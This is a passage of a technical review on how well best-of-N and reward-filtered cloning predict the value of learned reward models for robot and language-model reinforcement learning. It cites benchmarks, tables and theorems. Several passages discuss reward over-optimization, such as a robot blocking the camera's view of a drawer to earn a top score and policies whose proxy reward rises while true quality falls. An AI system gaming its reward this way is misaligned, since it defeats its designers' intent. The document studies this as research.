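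The factor N·u^(N−1) never exceeds N, so best-of-4 can't make any behavior more than four times as frequent. This cap is the test's most serious limitation as a substitute for training. Suppose the arm blocks the camera's view of the drawer in one attempt out of 1,000, and the reward model gives such attempts the maximum score. A pool of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and best-of-4 would raise their frequency to at most 0.4%. RL has no such cap and could make blocking the camera the robot's normal behavior.

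### Easy starts, missing successes and the bottom of the ranking

If a pool mixes starting positions, a reward model can score well by favoring easier starts rather than judging what the robot did. Suppose half of the attempts in a large pool began with the drawer slightly open and succeeded 80% of the time, while the other half began with it shut and succeeded 20% of the time. A reward model that scored attempts only by starting position, with slightly open starts higher, would reach a best-of-4 success rate of 76%, against 50% for a random choice.

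The engineer can prevent this by applying the estimator to each starting position separately and averaging the results. The model in the example then drops to 50%. Ten attempts from each of ten positions would make a pool of 100 attempts. A simulator can restore a starting position exactly, but with a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back as precisely as possible.

A small group of attempts may also contain no success, in which case every reward model scores zero on it, however good its ranking. With a policy that succeeds in 10% of trials, like the one Lee and colleagues started from on the drawer task, ten attempts would include no success 35% of the time. For their toy-monkey policy, which succeeded in 5% of trials, the figure is 60%. The test is therefore least informative for weak policies, which most need RL. Graded labels, such as how far the drawer opened, help, and the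 test can use them because sᵢ can be any number. It then measures the average quality of the chosen attempt rather than its chance of success.

Even in a good pool, choosing the best of N tests only the top of the ranking. In the worked example, the last three places have no weight. A reward model could score a half-open drawer below an untouched one and lose almost nothing on this test, as long as it ranked open drawers first. But a policy that rarely opens the drawer mostly produces failures like these, so if RL relies on a progress score to improve that policy, the order of the failures matters a great deal.

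Best-of-N also ignores how far apart the scores are and everything the reward model outputs before the rollout ends. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating success at reranking as evidence that a model's progress scores are calibrated.

### Selection and filtering on RRM-Bench-1K

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that includes a test close to best-of-N. It consists of 1,117 videos from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standardized tasks with real robots. The videos cover 52 tasks and five robots, two of which have two arms. All the failures happened while a policy was controlling the robot.

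Annotators went through each execution frame by frame and marked when the robot completed part of the task, failed an attempt or undid something it had achieved. A program turned these marks into a progress score over time, which falls when the robot loses progress. The annotators also judged whether each camera view showed enough to assess the task, and about a third of the videos gave only partial evidence.

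Four groups of videos concentrate on difficult cases:

- The robot makes the right motion without the required effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- It handles an object well but breaks a condition of the task, for example by putting the object in the wrong place.
- It achieves something and then loses it.
- The camera doesn't show the decisive detail.

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs, and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. For the selection test, they used 28 tasks whose executions ended at different levels of completion. In each task, they checked whether the execution with the highest final score was the most complete one.

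OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete execution in 85% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 82%. Jev 1.14 and Flora-Rewarder, a robot reward model with 27 billion parameters, both reached 75%. A random choice would have been right 44% of the time. TOPReward, which uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the statement that the task is complete, was right in 38% of cases.

With only 28 tasks, these figures are rough. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 68% to 94% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 57% to 87% for Flora-Rewarder and from 23% to 56% for TOPReward. The four leading models clearly beat chance, but the test can't distinguish between them, and TOPReward may be no worse than random. Some of the imprecision arises because the test makes a single choice from all the executions of a task. Averaging over smaller draws, as in the estimator above, would have given more precise estimates from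 the same labels.

The filtering test ranked executions by final score and kept the top 10%. The table shows the share of kept executions that were fully complete and two other measures from the benchmark. The F1 score in the last column, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of real losses of progress that a model detects with the share of its reported losses that are real.

| Evaluator | Fully complete among the top 10% | Kendall's tau | F1 for losses of progress |
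|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 93% | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| RynnValue 8B | 90% | 0.390 | 0.236 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| ProcVLM | 45% | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| VLAC 8B | 40% | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 47% | – | – |

RoboReward filters whole executions well but has the lowest F1 of the specialized models, because it detected only about 4% of the one-second steps in which the robot lost progress. Its five score levels are too coarse to register most changes, and its output stayed the same on about three quarters of the steps. Best-of-N would not reveal how this affects different RL algorithms. One that uses only the final score could still work well with RoboReward, but one that rewards progress at every step would rarely penalize the robot for dropping an object.

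Conversely, VLAC-Cut had the best F1 among the specialized single-camera models, yet it scored many failed executions as successes.

Ranking the models by Kendall's tau would give a different order. GPT-6.1 Sol has more than twice RoboReward's tau, but a slightly smaller share of complete executions in its top 10%. Tau covers the whole ranking, and the many ties in a five-level score reduce it, while the filter depends only on which executions reach the top. The small differences between the leading models may mean little, though, because most of the percentages would fit a kept set of about 30 executions. In a set that size, 93% and 87% differ by two executions.

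RoboChallenge runs many policies, so RRM-Bench-1K is not a best-of-N test of any particular one. Attempts by a strong and a weak policy are often easier to tell apart than two attempts by the same policy. An engineer can use the benchmark results to shortlist learned rewards, but should still collect a pool of attempts from the policy to be trained.

### Choosing among actions is a different test

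Robotics papers also use "best-of-N" for a method that runs while the robot is moving. It is common with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are policies built on a VLM. Many can produce a different short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, each time they run on the same camera image. The robot samples N chunks, executes the one with the highest score, takes a new image and repeats.

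The scorer, usually called a verifier, has to judge actions before the robot takes them, based on the current situation and the proposed movement. A physical robot can execute only one of the candidates, so there is no video of the others. It cannot try them in turn from the same position, because the first push may already have moved the drawer.

In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such a verifier on the policy's own rollouts. They labeled every action as a success or failure according to how its episode ended. The verifier has fewer than a million parameters and chose between only two candidates at a time. Using the verifier raised average success on three tasks with a real Franka arm from 44.7% to 67.3%, with 150 trials for each condition.

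A control in simulation suggests that the improvement came from the verifier's judgment. On four tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 78.8% of episodes, a random choice between two candidates in 77.5%, and the verifier's choice in 82.3%. Speed also matters. The small verifier took a median of 0.7 seconds per decision, compared with 7.4 seconds for GPT-6 and 27.7 seconds for GPT-5, and neither large model achieved a higher success rate than the small verifier.

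Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, instead trained their verifier to prefer whichever of two actions was closer to a human demonstrator's, and to suggest a direction in which to adjust the action. On a real robot, it raised average success from 72.9% to 88.6% over seven conditions with ten trials each. That gain is useful, but it doesn't show whether a reward model can recognize an open drawer, because this verifier never learned from outcomes.

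*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does test a trajectory reward, comparing Robometer with its own verifier in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. The verifier also learns from the outcomes of the policy's rollouts, but gives more weight to moments when the candidate actions differ strongly. To give Robometer videos to score, the researchers copied the simulator's state and recorded each of the 16 candidates running from the same moment.

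The policy alone succeeded in 43.1% of episodes. Choosing at random among the candidates gave 44.1%, choosing with Robometer 50.1%, and choosing with the paper's verifier 54.7%. So a trajectory reward could recognize better actions when it had video of their consequences, and easier starts can't explain the result because the candidates all started from the same state. But the experiment requires copying the state of the world, which isn't possible in a real kitchen.

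Action selection also applies far more pressure than choosing among finished rollouts, because the choices accumulate. On the real robot, Hsieh and colleagues limited episodes to 600 control steps and made a new choice every eight steps, which allows up to 75 choices per episode. Each choice between two candidates adds a divergence of up to log 2 − 1/2 = 0.19, so the total can reach 14.5. Choosing the best of N finished rollouts would require an N of more than five million to reach the same total. A small bias in a verifier can therefore steer the robot into situations that its policy would almost never reach alone. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a simulated case in which an ill-suited verifier cut a policy's success to less than a fifth on deliberately difficult instructions.

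### The missing comparison with training

None of these four robot studies used the scorers it tested to train policies with RL, so they can't show whether the reward model that performs best in a best-of-N test also produces the best policy when used for training.

Robometer filtered trajectories slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model on RRM-Bench-1K, and it also trained better policies in the real-arm experiments of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues. The order is the same, but the comparison is indirect because the results come from different tasks, and it covers only one pair of models with a small gap in filtering. A proper study would collect one matched pool of trajectories from a starting policy, rank several reward models by best-of-N, and then train that same policy against each.

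## Does best-of-N performance predict reinforcement learning in language models?

Language-model researchers can rank several reward models by best-of-N performance, train a policy against each, and compare that ranking with the ranking of the trained policies. Robot laboratories can seldom do this, but language-model training runs need only computing time, and a program can grade thousands of answers overnight. The few studies of this kind suggest that best-of-N usually identifies the worst reward models, but that the model it ranks first can be a poor choice for training.

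The studies come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL trains the language model to give answers that score highly. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, makes the better-scoring ones more likely and keeps each update small. The language model is the policy, and each answer corresponds to one rollout.

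Most of these papers measure how well a benchmark of recorded answers predicts best-of-N performance and the results of reinforcement-learning training. This doesn't establish whether best-of-N performance predicts training results, because the two can be uncorrelated with each other even if the benchmark correlates at 0.7 with each.

### Seventeen reward models with both outcomes

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. For the best-of-N test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other test sets, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt. Across the reward models, the benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality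 of the chosen answers.

The researchers also trained Tulu with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tasks. The benchmark only roughly predicted these averages. Among reward models suited to the policy, those with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about the same.

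Malik and colleagues compare best-of-N and PPO scores with the benchmark rather than with each other, but they list both scores for all 17 reward models, so readers can compare them directly. Before PPO training, the policy scored 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

| Reward models | Number | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, trained on prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
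| The same, but trained on deliberately flipped preferences | 3 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, trained on other prompts | 2 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a related model from Meta | 3 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the Spearman correlation between the two outcomes, which compares only their rank orders, is 0.14. The Pearson correlation is 0.85, but that is almost entirely due to one very poor reward model that came last on both. Without it, the Pearson correlation drops to about 0.2.

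The three Llama-based reward models ranked highest in best-of-16 but barely improved the policy in training. Choosing the best-of-16 winner would have produced a policy scoring 54.5, which is 6.2 points below the best policy and also below the 57.1 average from picking a reward model at random. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to the mismatch between reward model and policy, and a different penalty setting in PPO didn't close it. Tulu and Llama Instruct were mismatched even though both descend from the same base model.

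Best-of-N predicts reinforcement-learning performance much better if the engineer first excludes the mismatched candidates. Among the other 12 reward models, the Spearman correlation is 0.54, and the model with the highest best-of-16 score produced a policy only 0.3 points below the best. The correlation comes from best-of-N separating the three sabotaged models from the nine sound ones. Among those nine, the correlation is exactly zero, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points, so there was little difference to predict.

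Two details of the design may affect these numbers. The best-of-16 and PPO scores average over different sets of tasks. Each PPO score also comes from the best checkpoint found during training, so a reward model that improved the policy at first and ruined it later would still look good.

### Six reward models for personal preferences

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can recognize answers that suit a particular user. They used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training of a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model judged whether the answers met the user's stated needs. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results.

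Older benchmarks for personal preferences did worse, with correlations of 0.14 or below, but both figures are weak evidence. With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper's confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty in each model's accuracy, which was measured on roughly a thousand examples per subject area. They don't account for how the result would change with six other reward models.

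Ma and colleagues don't correlate best-of-16 with PPO either, but readers can again calculate the correlation from their raw scores. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over three subject areas.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 22.61 | 33.32 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 21.93 | 32.87 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 19.04 | 16.53 |
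| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 18.95 | 9.33 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 18.71 | 14.19 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 17.93 | 7.68 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 13.63 | 13.63 |

The reward models ranked in almost the same order under best-of-16 and reinforcement learning, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The benchmark's largest error was for InternLM2 1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy by far but came second in both. Without that model, the benchmark's correlations would rise from 0.26 and 0.37 to 0.70 and 0.90.

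All six reward models improved on the starting policy when used to choose the best of 16 of its answers, but PPO training with two of them made the policy worse. The PPO runs used no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which probably made such damage more likely. An engineer who had seen only the best-of-16 scores would have known which reward to prefer, but might have thought all six were safe to train on.

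### Two earlier studies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human judgment by letting one reward model play the part of the truth. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the "golden" reward, with the other nine as imperfect stand-ins, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible gain a policy achieved:

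share of gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average golden reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized for the stand-in, and π* is the policy optimized in the same way for the golden reward.

Accuracy on recorded pairs of answers had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link between accuracy and regret weak because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The ten models differed mainly in the amount of label noise, and the 90 pairs they form are far from independent. The checkpoints that Lee and colleagues tested in simulation also differed mainly in one respect.

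Unlike the two studies above, this one used a small best-of-N score directly to predict training results. The score measured how much of the possible improvement a reward model achieved when choosing among five answers, and its correlation with the PPO result was 0.67. Accuracy over all pairs of the same five answers had the same correlation, and accuracy on a single pair per prompt had a correlation of 0.64. Collecting several answers per prompt therefore improved the prediction a little, but picking the best answer was no more informative than comparing the answers in pairs.

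Accuracy predicted best-of-N results better when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones. It predicted PPO results better when the pairs compared top answers with middling ones, presumably because PPO training moves the policy toward answers that were rare at the start.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and tested it against user votes. Nine reward models each labeled answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones during training. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for blind comparisons of language models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

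The benchmark reached a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the users' ranking. This study compared best-of-N with training, using several measures of how well each reward model picked correct answers from up to 32 candidates. Two simpler measures predicted the votes better than these did. They were pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a reward model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one). Frick and colleagues suggest that best-of-N measures might be more useful for algorithms with a greater risk of over-optimization. The study couldn't test that because it trained with DPO, which doesn't let the policy search for new answers that the reward model overrates.

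### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while RL also depends on their sizes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, since the best candidate always gets the highest score. RL with the same reward model can still be very slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce.

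The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs for one prompt. The paper's first theorem concerns policies that choose each word from a probability distribution, as language models do, and that follow the exact gradient in very small steps. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

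The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the one used in training.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a robot opens a drawer with probability p, and a single parameter θ controls that probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). One reward model scores every success 1 and every failure 0. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. If g is the gap between the two scores, the slope of the average reward with respect to θ is g·p(1 − p), so the second reward produces a slope 50 times smaller. For a policy that starts at 10% success, the comparison looks like this:

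| | Scores 1 and 0 | Scores 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 success | 34% | 34% |
| Reward variance | 0.09 | 0.000036 |
| Slope at the start | 0.09 | 0.0018 |
| Training time to reach 50% success, in arbitrary units | 13 | 664 |
| Highest success worth reaching under a KL penalty of 0.05 | Nearly 100% | 14% |

The variance is 2,500 times smaller, so the theorem's lower bound on training time rises about 14-fold, while the actual slowdown is 50-fold. The last row applies when the algorithm subtracts a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, as RLHF usually does. The best policy then multiplies the starting odds of success by e^(g/λ), where g is the gap. With a gap of 0.02, that factor is only 1.5, and success would level off at 14% however long training ran.

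A second theorem is stronger but applies only to simplified policies with one adjustable number per possible output. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate reward gives a high score to one excellent output and ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order. RL can learn that output quickly, but best-of-N would usually perform poorly because most groups of candidates don't contain it.

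A third theorem shows that which of two rewards is better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward may distinguish among one policy's outputs but not another's.

Razin and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, for six epochs against several rewards, using a separate reward model to measure true quality. One of the rewards was this same measure with its scores squeezed closer together, so its accuracy was 100% but its variance was only 0.111. The other five were learned reward models with variances from 0.314 to 0.630, and they ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The squeezed reward improved true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance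 and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations are based on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to make accuracy fail as a predictor.

Accuracy still mattered in the longer run. With a learned reward, true quality leveled off sooner and could later fall. In a separate experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training with it produced the largest gain in its own score but not the best policy.

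### Does rescaling the scores solve the problem?

In the drawer example, subtracting 0.49 from every score and multiplying by 50 turns 0.51 and 0.49 into 1 and 0, so the small gap is no longer a problem. Standardizing the scores, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, also solves it. If a reward takes only two values, then, a small gap between them is no reason to reject the reward.

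Standardization stops working when most of the spread in rewards comes from something other than success or failure. Suppose the camera sits closer to the drawer in half of the starting positions. The reward model gives a failure 0.69 and a success 0.71 in those positions, but 0.29 and 0.31 in the others. It ranks attempts perfectly within each position, so the best-of-N result is also perfect. But the standard deviation over all attempts is 0.20, so after standardization a success scores only 0.1 above a failure. With a 0-or-1 reward and a 10% success rate, the difference would be 3.3.

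Standardizing separately for each starting position would fix this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common successor to PPO, does the equivalent for language models by sampling several answers to the same prompt and standardizing their rewards within that group. A robot would have to make several attempts from each starting position, as in the best-of-N test.

Even then, rare bad attempts can weaken the signal that separates successes from ordinary misses. Suppose that from one position 10% of attempts open the drawer and score 0.51, 85% miss the handle and score 0.49, and 5% shove the whole cabinet and score 0. The ranking is still perfect, but the shoves account for nearly all of the variance, so a success scores only 0.19 standard deviations above an ordinary miss. The algorithm would first learn to stop shoving the cabinet. After that, standardizing the new scores would restore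 the gap, so in this case learning to open the drawer is only delayed.

Razin and colleagues considered this reply. They had already put all their rewards on a common scale, and training with the squeezed one was still slow. They also argue that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a limited number of samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards enlarges the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards didn't change the pattern. They leave open whether better scaling or more samples per prompt would help.

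### How true quality falls under pressure

The idea that a policy can keep gaining reward while its true quality falls is older than these studies. The classic measurements are by Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 also used one reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They plotted true quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted a different curve for each method:

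- for best-of-N, gain = d(α − β·d)
- for RL, gain = d(α − β·log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values of α and β. Both curves rise, peak and then fall.

A best-of-N test covers only the beginning of its curve. The value of d is about 1.4 with N = 16 and only about 2.5 with the 1,280 answers per prompt that Wen and colleagues sampled. RL can reach much larger values of d, so it may pass its peak even when a best-of-N test of any practical size still shows steady improvement.

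Later work made the picture less regular. The simplest explanation for over-optimization is that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, the expected true reward is a fixed fraction of the learned one:

expected true reward = learned reward × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

where σ² is the variance of the true reward, τ² that of the noise, and both rewards average zero. If the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. Under this model, true quality grows more slowly than it seems to, but it never falls. Wen and colleagues found pairs of reward models that behaved this way, with almost no decline as best-of-N pressure increased. With a different model as the truth, quality declined for nearly every stand-in, even at similar accuracy. A decline means that some high-scoring answers are systematically bad, which neither accuracy nor a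 noise level can show.

The newer studies also identify factors that a curve for a single reward model and policy leaves out. Results depend heavily on whether the reward model suits the policy in the study by Malik and colleagues, and on how far apart the reward model's scores are in the study by Razin and colleagues.

### What should carry over to robots

Best-of-N should be useful for rejecting bad robot rewards, as it was for the sabotaged language rewards. A reward model that can't pick out successes among a policy's own attempts is unlikely to improve that policy's success rate. The starting policy should also matter for robots, although the reason may differ from the one in *RewardBench 2*, because robot policies and the VLMs that score them are rarely derived from the same model in the way that Tulu's policy and reward models were.

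The score gap is also worth measuring on robots, and it can be computed from the labeled attempts already collected for best-of-N. For each starting position, it is the average score of the successes minus that of the failures, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. A low result suggests that training will be slow, even if the ranking is perfect.

Long episodes are a reason for caution in applying these results to robots. In these RLHF studies, a reward model scores a finished answer once, and nothing outside the language model reacts while it is writing. A robot's early movement changes every later camera image, and a discount factor makes late rewards worth less. For example, if γ is 0.99, a failure that ends the episode after 20 steps with a score of 0.49 has a discounted value of 0.40, while a success after 60 steps with a score of 0.51 has a discounted value of 0.28. RL would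 therefore favor the quick failure, although best-of-N on the final scores would choose the success. Subtracting 0.49 from both scores fixes this particular problem, so the choice of zero point matters more for robots than for language models.

Exploration is also harder for robots than for language models, whose training usually starts from a policy that already gives some good answers and can sample many answers to the same prompt. For a robot that opens the drawer in 1% of attempts, a perfect 0-or-1 reward has a variance of only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at 50% success. The theory therefore predicts that weak robot policies will learn slowly from any reward that recognizes only success. Best-of-N is also uninformative when a policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model for their best-of-16 test because stronger ones gave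 too many correct answers.

Robot pools are also small. Wen and colleagues' best-of-1,280 results used about 3.5 million answers to 2,733 prompts, whereas a robot pool has perhaps 100 attempts.

The language-model evidence applies less directly to dense rewards, which score progress at every step. The studies here tested rewards that give one score per answer, so they provide no evidence about scoring mistakes within an attempt, such as RoboReward's failure to detect most losses of progress.

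The training algorithms differ too. Razin's theorems cover policies that choose among discrete outputs and follow the gradient of the average reward. DSRL, which several of the real-arm experiments used, instead chooses a continuous noise input for a frozen policy. This may make best-of-N a better predictor, because the frozen policy limits how far behavior can move. When Wen and colleagues kept PPO closer to its starting policy with a KL penalty of 0.05, the correlation between accuracy and the training result rose from 0.48 to 0.67, although the most accurate reward model was then less likely to train the best policy.

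## What does imitating only the behavior a reward selects reveal?

A best-of-N test only selects the rollout that the reward model scores highest. Reward-filtered behavior cloning also trains a policy to copy the selected rollouts and runs that policy on the robot. The result shows whether the behavior that a reward model scores highly is worth imitating. Training is ordinary supervised learning on existing recordings, so failed exploration can't affect it.

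### The procedure and the loss

Suppose an engineer has 100 recorded attempts to open a drawer, some successful and some not. The test has four steps:

1. Each candidate reward model scores all 100 attempts.
2. For each reward model, the engineer keeps the attempts with the highest scores, or keeps everything but gives the better parts more weight.
3. A supervised-learning algorithm clones each selection, always with the same starting policy, settings and number of training steps.
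4. The robot runs each cloned policy, and people count the successes.

Let ℓᵢ measure how far the policy's action is from the recorded one in training sample i, and let Rᵢ be the score of the attempt that the sample comes from. With a hard threshold c, training minimizes

L = Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≥ c]·ℓᵢ / Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ ≥ c]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weighted form replaces the bracket with a weight wᵢ:

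L = Σᵢ wᵢ·ℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With a shared threshold, a reward model that gives higher scores would select more training data than one that gives lower scores. Keeping the same number of attempts for every model avoids this.

Weights can also vary within an attempt, so the test can check whether a reward model detects setbacks as they happen, which best-of-N does not. If a robot misses the handle twice and then opens the drawer, the attempt succeeds, but the two misses are poor examples to copy. Only a reward model that detects them as they happen can give them less weight.

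Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, turned this idea into a formula. Their reward model estimates progress φ between 0 and 1 at each moment. For each training sample, they compute the gain over the next 25 actions, or about 0.8 seconds:

gᵢ = φ(t + 25) − φ(t)

With μ and σ as the running mean and standard deviation of these gains, the weight is

- 1 if gᵢ is above 0.01
- 0 if gᵢ is negative
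- [gᵢ − (μ − 2σ)] / 4σ otherwise, cut off at 0 and 1.

A steady gain of 0.01 would finish the task in about a minute and a half, a pace that only the best 5% of the demonstrations reached. If μ and σ are both 0.004, a gain of 0.004 has a weight of 0.5 and a gain of zero has a weight of 0.25, so samples in which the robot is motionless still count a little. If a coarse reward's output rarely changes, most samples have a gain of zero and therefore the same weight, so the reward has little effect and the result is close to ordinary cloning.

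### Roughly one step of policy improvement

Let R(τ) be 1 if the reward model accepts rollout τ and 0 if it doesn't. For a policy π that assigns probabilities to its actions, the direction in which RL first changes the policy is

∇V = E[R(τ)·∇log π(τ)]

where the average runs over the policy's own rollouts. Cloning the accepted rollouts makes them more probable, and its first gradient is the same expression divided by the share of rollouts accepted. If the recordings come from the starting policy, the first small update of filtered cloning therefore points in the same direction as the first update of RL against that reward.

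After that, RL collects new attempts with the changed policy and scores them, while cloning keeps training on the old ones. Even a perfect clone would reproduce only the accepted part of the old behavior.

The fewer rollouts the engineer keeps, the further the clone moves from the starting policy. If the engineer keeps the top fraction q of rollouts and the clone copies them perfectly, no behavior becomes more than 1/q times as frequent, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/q). Keeping the top half gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, close to that from picking the best of 4 rollouts. Keeping the top 10% gives 2.3 nats, about the same as picking the best of 26.

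Some offline RL algorithms also end in weighted cloning. In the version of implicit Q-learning that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used for Robometer, each recorded action has a weight of exp(A/β), where A is its estimated advantage and β controls how sharply the weights differ. The advantage comes from learned value functions, which can credit an early movement for a much later success. Reward-filtered cloning doesn't learn value functions, which removes a source of training failures but leaves untested how well a value function could learn from the reward.

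### What false positives do to the training data

Let p be the share of recorded attempts that truly succeeded, t the share of successes that the reward model accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The share of true successes in the kept data, its purity, is

purity = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 30 of 100 drawer attempts succeeded and the reward model accepts 90% of the successes. If it also accepts 10% of the failures, the kept data contain 27 successes and 7 failures, a purity of 79%. If it instead accepts 30% of the failures, the kept data include 21 failures and the purity drops to 56%.

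If each cloned policy succeeded as often as the attempts it copied, the engineer would have to distinguish a 79% success rate from a 56% one. That takes about 60 trials per policy for 80% power at the 5% significance level, three times the usual 20.

Weak policies make the problem worse, because the ratio of successes to failures in the kept data is the original ratio multiplied by t/f. With 10 successes in 100 attempts, the same two reward models would produce purities of 50% and 25%. Missing half the successes lowers purity as much as accepting twice as many failures, and also leaves fewer successes to learn from.

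Measured error rates can be far higher than in these examples. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models on four tasks that require precision, such as inserting a memory stick. They trained or adapted each model for each task, then used it to score 30 successful and 30 failed attempts. An attempt counted as accepted if its final progress was above 0.8 and its average progress over the last third was above 0.6. The last column applies the purity formula with p = 0.3.

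| Reward model | Successes accepted, of 30 | Failures accepted, of 30 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 26 | 16 | 41% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 29 | 22 | 36% |
| Robometer | 30 | 24 | 35% |
| ReWiND | 30 | 29 | 31% |

Without a filter, the figure would be 30%, so a hard threshold with these models would barely clean the data. The comparison may be unfair to some of them, though. SARM ran without the annotated task stages it normally learns from. A model that scores nearly every attempt above 0.8 may also still rank the attempts well, in which case keeping the top 10% could work much better than the shared threshold.

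### Which comparisons make the result informative?

A cloned policy that beats the starting policy doesn't prove that the reward model chose well. The extra training may have helped by itself, or the attempts may have been good enough to copy without any selection. Three further policies help to separate these explanations:

- A clone of all the attempts shows what extra training achieves without a reward model.
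- A clone of a random subset, equal in size to the selected one, shows the effect of having less data. For the weighted form, the engineer can shuffle the weights among the samples.
- A clone of the attempts that people marked as successes shows how much a nearly perfect filter could achieve.

With s for the success rate of each policy, the reward model's share of the possible gain is

(s_reward − s_random) / (s_human − s_random)

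If imitating a random subset leads to 30% success, a subset selected by human labels to 70% and one selected by the reward model to 50%, the reward model achieves half of the human labels' improvement over random selection. If the human labels hardly beat the random subset, the engineer can't use the dataset to distinguish between reward models and needs a different dataset.

The same recordings can lead to very different policies depending on which reward model selects from them. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 60 real rollouts on each of four tasks and scored them with two reward models, the open VLM Qwen3-VL without further training and LRM, the same VLM fine-tuned to predict task progress. Each rollout's score was the average of its three highest progress estimates from up to ten frames. They duplicated the best rollouts in the training data, cut promising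 ones off shortly after their peak and discarded the rest. They then tested each policy in 60 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Cloned with Qwen3-VL scores | Cloned with LRM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

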